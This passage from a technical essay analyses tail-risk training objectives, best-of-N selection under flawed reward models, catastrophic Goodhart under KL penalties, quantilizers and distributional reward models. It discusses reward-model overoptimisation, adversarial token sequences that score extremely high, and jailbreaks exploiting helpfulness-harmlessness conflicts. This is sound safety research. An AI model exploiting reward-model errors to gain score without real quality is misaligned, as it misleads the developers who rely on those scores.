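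The gradient leads to the same conclusion. At 50% accuracy, making an answer correct raises its expected advantage by 0.84, regardless of the question's difficulty, because the other four marks in the bundle are independent of it. Ren and colleagues found that GRPO and RiskPO had nearly equal average rewards during training, but RiskPO had higher rewards in the lower tail. Random bundles cannot produce a lasting gap like this, so it would have to come from some other distribution, such as the pass rates of individual questions.

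### Why both tails can encourage exploration

Ren and colleagues argue that a lower-tail objective keeps a model exploring, and they report that RiskPO's answers stay more varied than GRPO's. Researchers also report more varied answers from the best-of-k methods described earlier, which emphasise the upper tail. Both claims can be true if the tails belong to different distributions.

As shown earlier, best-of-k training gives the most weight to questions that the model usually fails. Training on the half of the questions with the lowest pass rates does the same. Focusing on the upper tail of answers to each question can therefore favour the same hard questions as focusing on the lower tail of pass rates across questions.

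Pooling over questions therefore explains the agreement for methods that rank questions by pass rate, but not RiskPO's results, because random bundling gives every question the same expected weight. The paper's theoretical argument has a related weakness. It compares how strongly different advantages favour answers that are already likely, but for a single right-or-wrong question, any such advantage takes only two values on average, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Reducing the difference between these values slows learning and the loss of variety by the same factor.

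Details of the training probably matter more. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by at least 2, compared with 0.84 for RiskPO at 50% accuracy. GRPO therefore takes larger steps unless the optimiser compensates. RiskPO's bundles also add noise from unrelated questions, and its negative advantages push probability towards answers that the model has not sampled. The results for different bundle sizes fit this account. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy was 65.8% without bundling, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten, although the optimum is the same for each.

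Ren and colleagues tested a risk-seeking version that gave the extra weight to the highest bundle scores. Its answers quickly lost variety, and its accuracy on MATH stopped improving at about 54%, compared with 56% for the standard version. A high bundle score requires success on several different questions, whereas best-of-k training rewards one success among several attempts at the same question, so this result does not count against best-of-k training. The two versions of RiskPO have the same expected update at 50% accuracy, so isolating the effect of risk preference would require a comparison with matched noise and baselines.

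### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

The most serious objection to lower-tail training as a safety measure is that the training samples may never include the worst failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 responses appears in about one of every 195 batches of 512, but a service that generates ten million responses a day would produce about 100 of them daily. A smaller α changes how much such a response affects training but does not make it appear more often in the samples.

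Testing has the same limit. If 1,000 independent responses contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Suppose severity scores range from 0 to 1 and those unseen failures all score 1. They would add at most 0.06 to the average of the worst 5%, which may be tolerable. But they would make up all of the worst 0.1%, whose average could then be 1, so the sample gives no useful upper limit on that average. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million responses without a failure.

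Sampling many responses to a few prompts gives weaker evidence than spreading the same number of responses over more prompts. If one prompt in 500 triggers a failure, a test with 100 prompts has an 82% chance of including no such prompt, however many responses it draws for each. This matters for methods that control the worst responses to each prompt separately, because good results on every tested prompt do not rule out failures on others.

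Statistical calibration can use a sample to provide a guarantee about a model's worst responses. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a model using only its outputs, and control a chosen weighted average of loss quantiles with high confidence. Their method also corrects for differences between an automatic scorer and human judgements. The guarantee applies only to the chosen risk measure and to prompts like those in the calibration data, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

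Developers can also use adversarial prompts to make failures common enough to measure and train on, although the resulting failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. Training against frequent failures may also prevent rarer ones with the same cause, and RAD's HarmBench results offer modest support for this. The reduction in unsafe responses from 7% to 3% is large enough to observe directly, but the results don't show how often the same model would produce something far worse than anything in the test.

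## Errors and uncertainty in the reward model's tail

When the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful response a high score, lower-tail training can miss the response and upper-tail objectives favor it. Best-of-64 puts about half its weight on the top 1% of a prompt's scores, but a test set of 1,000 typical responses contains only about ten of these. Reward model benchmarks usually report the share of pairs a model orders correctly, and errors confined to the top 1% hardly change that share.

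### From proxy scores to true utility

Let T(u) be the average true utility of responses at quantile u of the proxy score. Best-of-N returns a response whose score quantile has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, so the average true utility of the selected response is

V_N = ∫₀¹ T(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The weights are the same as in the formula for best-of-N's expected reward, but T replaces the reward quantile function. Unlike a quantile function, which never decreases as u rises, T decreases wherever higher scores go to worse responses.

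Suppose true utility equals the score's quantile u for the lower 98% of scores and is 0.2 for the top 2%. The reward model then orders about 97% of pairs correctly. If we select the highest-scoring sample, average utility is 0.48 with one sample, peaks at 0.77 with eight, and drops to 0.41 with 64, which is worse than not selecting. The proxy score of the selected response keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

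Rescaling the scores with an increasing function does not remove these selection errors, because it leaves every response's quantile unchanged, so T and V_N stay the same at every N. This applies to taking logarithms, ranking the responses and converting scores to reference quantiles. A model that learns to imitate best-of-N exactly also repeats the errors and has the same true utility.

*Whether or Where?* derives what one more sample adds:

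V_{N+1} − V_N = ∫₀¹ uᴺ(1 − u) dT(u).

The factor uᴺ(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first N responses lies below quantile u and the next response lies above it. It is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of going from 64 to 65 samples depends mostly on whether T is rising near the 98th percentile. If T never falls, extra samples never hurt on average. If T rises to a single peak and then falls, V_N does the same or falls from the start, so a developer can stop at the first decrease. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce several peaks, in which case this stopping rule fails.

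A defect confined to the highest scores is hard to detect at small N because it barely changes V_N. If utility lies between 0 and 1, changing T only in the top 0.1% of scores changes V_N by at most about 0.004 at N = 4 and 0.06 at N = 64, but by up to about 0.63 at N = 1,000.

### How the shape of the errors matters

Suppose half of all responses are good (utility 1), half are bad (utility 0), and the score is the utility plus an error. A very high score can come from a good response with a large error or from a bad response with an error one unit larger. The table shows the probability that a response is good, given its score. In the first three columns, the errors are independent of utility and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the last column, the errors are Gaussian with a standard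 deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t | Gaussian, wider for bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% | below 0.1% |
| 16 | above 99.9% | 73% | 56% | below 0.1% |

Large Gaussian errors become rare so quickly that the smaller error is soon the only plausible explanation for a high score. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant exponential rate, so increasing the score beyond 1 adds no information. With Student-t errors, an error of 16 is almost as likely as one of 15, so the probability returns towards the original 50% as the score rises.

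*Whether or Where?* proves the general version for any bounded utility that is independent of the error. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the highest possible utility under Gaussian errors and levels off above the average under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors such as Student-t, it returns to the prior mean, which is the average utility of an unselected response. The best number of samples is 11 in the Student-t example above and 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives much heavier tails.

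The limiting behaviour depends on the heaviest-tailed component of the error, however rare it is. If one score in 10,000 had a heavy-tailed error and the rest had Gaussian errors, best-of-64 would lose at most 0.6% of the utility range, but utility would return to the average for large enough N. A finite pool of test responses therefore cannot rule out a decline at larger N.

The last column drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality. To score 8, a bad response needs an error of four standard deviations, while a good response needs one of seven, so almost every response with that score is bad. Best-of-N then does worse than random selection, even though all the errors are Gaussian. In general, if errors are Gaussian and their width depends on utility, best-of-N converges to the utility level with the widest errors, which helps if that level is the highest and hurts if it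 is one of the lowest.

### Synthetic and real tests

The synthetic tests in *Whether or Where?* used up to 512 samples. The main set drew utility uniformly from between −1.73 and 1.73 and combined nine types of error with six levels of correlation between score and utility, giving 54 settings. Utility clearly fell after a peak in 24 of them, all with Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Gaussian errors never produced a decline, and Laplace errors never produced a clear one. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no clear decline either. The theory predicts that one eventually occurs, but 512 samples do not reach far enough into the tail to show it.

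A more accurate reward model delayed the decline in utility without preventing it. For the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 samples to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. In a separate test, errors were Gaussian but widest for the worst responses. Utility peaked and then fell in four of six settings. The largest fall, 1.94, put best-of-N below random selection. The reward model in one of these four settings ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

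Declines were much rarer with real reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in the math datasets MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four learned reward models scored them. Each model scored the answers once with the question and once without it, making 16 conditions. Only one condition showed a statistically significant decline. When Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. The decline was no longer significant when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept, so it may have been caused by the unfamiliar input format, which few developers would use.

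The broadest test used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks. The test covered 13 learned reward models, for 65 combinations of reward model and task. In 59 of these, the top eighth of responses by score was more accurate than the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
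|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. In four of the other five, selection hurt from the second sample onwards. Their rank accuracies were near or below 50%, which suggests that these reward models ranked code poorly in general, not just among the highest-scored answers. Rank accuracy also predicted where limiting N would help about as well as the tail measure did (0.97 against 0.98, where 0.5 is chance). The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing which answers are correct, was not a useful predictor.

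Limiting N, with the limit chosen on half the prompts and tested on the other half, raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six failing ones. A selection rule that favours high-ranked responses without always taking the top one did about as well.

These results support best-of-N with up to 32 samples on most of the tasks tested, but they give little evidence about the top 1% of scores. They also depend on which model's responses are scored. The eighth of Llama 3 8B's programs that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points more accurate than average, while the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's programs was 12.7 points less accurate. Training changes a policy's responses, so an audit done before training may not apply afterwards.

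### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty cannot guarantee this when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

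The construction moves a small amount of probability to extreme rewards. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ for t of at least 1, so the average reward is 1.5 and one response in a billion exceeds 1,000. A policy that raises this share to one in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference model, has an average reward of 3.0 and a KL divergence of only 0.013. With Gaussian rewards, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 here. If the extreme rewards are errors, true utility hardly changes, because 99.9% of responses still follow the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

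When the reward is heavy-tailed, ordinary RLHF has no optimal policy. The normalising constant in its explicit solution is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β. The policy that training finds then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely make both the reward and the divergence large than settle at the harmless-looking policy above.

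Rescaling the reward matters here, although it makes no difference to best-of-N. Using the reference quantile as the reward keeps it between 0 and 1, so a divergence of 0.013 can raise its average by at most 0.08. But the order of the responses is unchanged, so a response with a mistakenly high score still ranks near the top. Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding a reward distorts incentives when true utility has a heavy tail, as profits from stock trading do.

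If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's average utility without limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of the paper's examples, utility is standard normal, and errors are Gaussian for responses with utility between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. Average utility among responses scoring above a threshold then stops improving as the threshold rises. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because among the responses with errors, those with higher utility need a smaller error to pass the threshold.

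To measure tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed for adversarial attacks. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these sequences 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the sequence is not an efficient way to exploit the reward model.

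The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and errors can depend on quality even when scores are light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and utility are dependent, which is consistent with the last column of the table above.

### Win rate and expected utility

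Theoretical conclusions about best-of-N depend on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues (2025) judged it by expected true reward, assumed a small mean squared error in the reward model, and concluded that it is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate against the reference model. They measure the reward model's error by ε, roughly the probability that it orders two responses from the reference model differently from the true reward. Rescaling the reward model's scores changes neither ε nor the response that best-of-N selects.

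For a single prompt and independent samples, they bound how far best-of-N's win rate can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

N·ε + (the comparison policy's probability in excess of N times the reference model's).

The first term covers reward-model errors, which selection can make at most N times as common. The second covers good responses that are too rare for N samples to find. When N balances the two terms, the worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can achieve by drawing samples from the reference model and scoring them.

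This result concerns the best possible guarantee, and that guarantee is weak. In the ordinary MATH-500 tests above, the reward models misordered between 19% and 26% of pairs. If ε is about that size, the first term exceeds 1 once there are five or six samples, and the bound is no longer informative. Yet none of those reward models showed a supported decline up to 256 samples. Sriraman and Block report no experiments.

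A policy can also have a high win rate despite occasionally giving disastrous responses. Suppose one reference response in 1,000 has a utility of −100, the rest are uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks responses correctly except that it puts the disastrous ones at the top. It misorders only 0.2% of pairs. Best-of-64 returns a disastrous response 6.2% of the time and still beats a fresh reference response 92% of the time, but average utility falls from 0.4 under the reference policy to −5.3. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε cannot in general limit the loss in expected reward. They argue that the size of a reward means little when people only compare responses. This argument is reasonable for writing style but less so for medical advice or code that controls equipment.

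Because best-of-N can still get worse as N grows, one proposal is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the response is chosen at random from the top 50. The error term in the bound is then M·ε, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee, though the developer still has to choose M well.

### Quantilizers

This rule is a sampled version of a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a way to use a score without fully optimising it. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by score and samples at random from the top fraction q, so each output in that fraction is 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

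Its safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(y) be any non-negative cost, including one that nobody has measured. Since no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

E_quantilizer[c] = E_trusted[c · (density ratio)] ≤ (1/q) · E_trusted[c].

If q = 0.05, expected cost is at most 20 times its value under the trusted distribution. It reaches that limit when every costly output is in the top 5% by score. The bound holds regardless of the shape of the errors or their relation to quality.

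Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so by the same argument it raises expected cost by at most a factor of N. The table compares best-of-16 with two quantilizers, one with the same largest density ratio and one with the same KL divergence. The last two columns use the proxy score, and the final one also assumes that scores are Gaussian.

| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Win rate | Gain in average score |
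|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77σ |
| Top 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% | 1.97σ |
| Top 16.0% | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% | 1.52σ |

The quantilizer achieves a higher score than best-of-N under the same limit on expected cost, because it makes every output in its top fraction as likely as the limit allows. Best-of-N achieves the higher score at the same KL divergence, but has a weaker cost guarantee.

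KL divergence alone gives no comparable guarantee. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy with a divergence of 0.013 made some responses a million times as likely as they were under the reference policy. Training on reference quantiles limits this ratio, at least at the theoretical optimum. The largest ratio is about 1/β with the plain quantile as the reward and exactly 1 + 1/β with its logarithm. Ordinary RLHF has no such limit when scores are unbounded.

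A quantilizer's average true utility is the average of T over the top fraction q. In the first example, where the top 2% of responses have a utility of 0.2, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 averages 0.72 however many samples it uses to find the threshold, while best-of-N falls towards 0.2 as N grows. But with q = 0.02, the quantilizer also averages 0.2. The same problem occurred in the six failing combinations on MBPP+, where a random choice from the top eighth was less accurate than a random choice from all the responses.

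The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted distribution is. If the reference model writes insecure code 1% of the time, a factor of 16 allows insecure code up to 16% of the time. Applying a quantilizer separately at each step multiplies the factors, so using q = 0.1 at each of ten turns could make some conversations ten billion times as likely. A developer who wants a useful bound has to apply the quantilizer to whole responses or conversations.

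### Reward models that predict a distribution

Another approach is to have the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each response, so that a developer can score the response by a lower quantile. Suppose one response has a predicted mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the predictions are Gaussian, the 10% quantile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so the responses score 0.64 and 0.54, and the first ranks higher despite its lower mean. If every response had the same standard deviation, subtracting this penalty would not affect selection. The method helps only when the predicted distributions are wider for responses whose means are too high.

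This quantile describes the possible rewards of one response, unlike CVaR over sampled responses, which describes how rewards vary from one response to another.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is one unit too high nine times as much as one that is one unit too low, so the loss is lowest when 10% of the labels fall below the prediction. A second network computes a weight for each attribute from the prompt, and the final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

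This last step can hide a conflict between attributes. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, every quantile of the combined distribution is 0.5, which looks like complete certainty that the response is middling. A true mixture of the two distributions would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, Dorka's model scored 91.2, slightly higher than the 90.8 scored by ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka's model did better on difficult chat (78.5 against 76.8) but worse on safety (91.1 against 92.2). These scores use only the mean of each predicted distribution, so they don't show whether the quantiles are accurate.

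Dorka also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The first maximised the mean predicted reward, and the second maximised the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted rewards r. The second objective is an exponential utility that emphasises low rewards, rather than a lower quantile. With λ = 2, a response equally likely to have a reward of 0.2 or 1.0 counts the same as one with a certain reward of 0.45, although its mean reward is 0.6. The second version had higher predicted reward quantiles from 5% to 25% than the first, and a similar mean. But these results come from the same reward model used in training, and no person or independent model checked whether the worst responses had improved.

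Dorka aims to capture variation in the labels, such as disagreement between people, rather than the model's lack of knowledge. A response unlike anything in the training data can therefore get a narrow but wrong predicted distribution. Optimisation tends to find such responses, so this kind of uncertainty estimate offers limited protection against errors in the upper tail.

### Disagreement and minority preferences

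In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is information that affects people's judgements but never reaches the reward model. Examples are a rater's income and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one. They prove that, with hidden context, standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. Borda count depends on how many raters prefer a response, regardless of how much it matters to each.

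In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the majority's choices removes information that the others need. The table assigns illustrative utilities to this case, assuming 80% of raters are in the majority, and compares it with a second pair of responses.

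| Response | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the grant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Includes the grant | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Generic advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Advice tailored to the minority | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.4 |

In each pair, 80% of raters prefer the first response, so a standard reward model ranks it higher, although the second has the higher average utility. The 10% quantile ranks the second response higher in the first pair because omitting the grant seriously harms a fifth of users. In the second pair, it still favors the majority's choice. The tailored advice greatly benefits the minority, but the majority mildly dislikes it, and the lower quantile reflects only that dislike.

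A lower quantile thus protects a minority from responses that harm it, but can also keep the minority from getting responses that others dislike. The protection also depends on the group's size. If low-income students were 5% of raters instead of 20%, the 10% quantile would not reflect their preferences and would favour omitting the grant. Lowering the quantile level would include them, but would also let a smaller group veto a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences even under standard training, and a veto would give them another reason to exaggerate their dislikes.

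Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each response from such comparisons. They tested it on a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Many jailbreak attacks on chatbots exploit the conflict between these two goals. An answer to a harmful request scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, and cautious scoring penalises that spread. They report that cautious scoring made the reward model far less likely to prefer the jailbroken response.

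Low ratings should count when they reflect real harm, but a rule that gives them extra weight would also penalise a frank answer to a legitimate question about drug doses if some raters thought the subject too risky. The predicted spread of ratings does not show which raters are right. When raters disagree because users have different needs, giving the reward model the missing context, such as a student's income, lets it score each answer for the person who asked.
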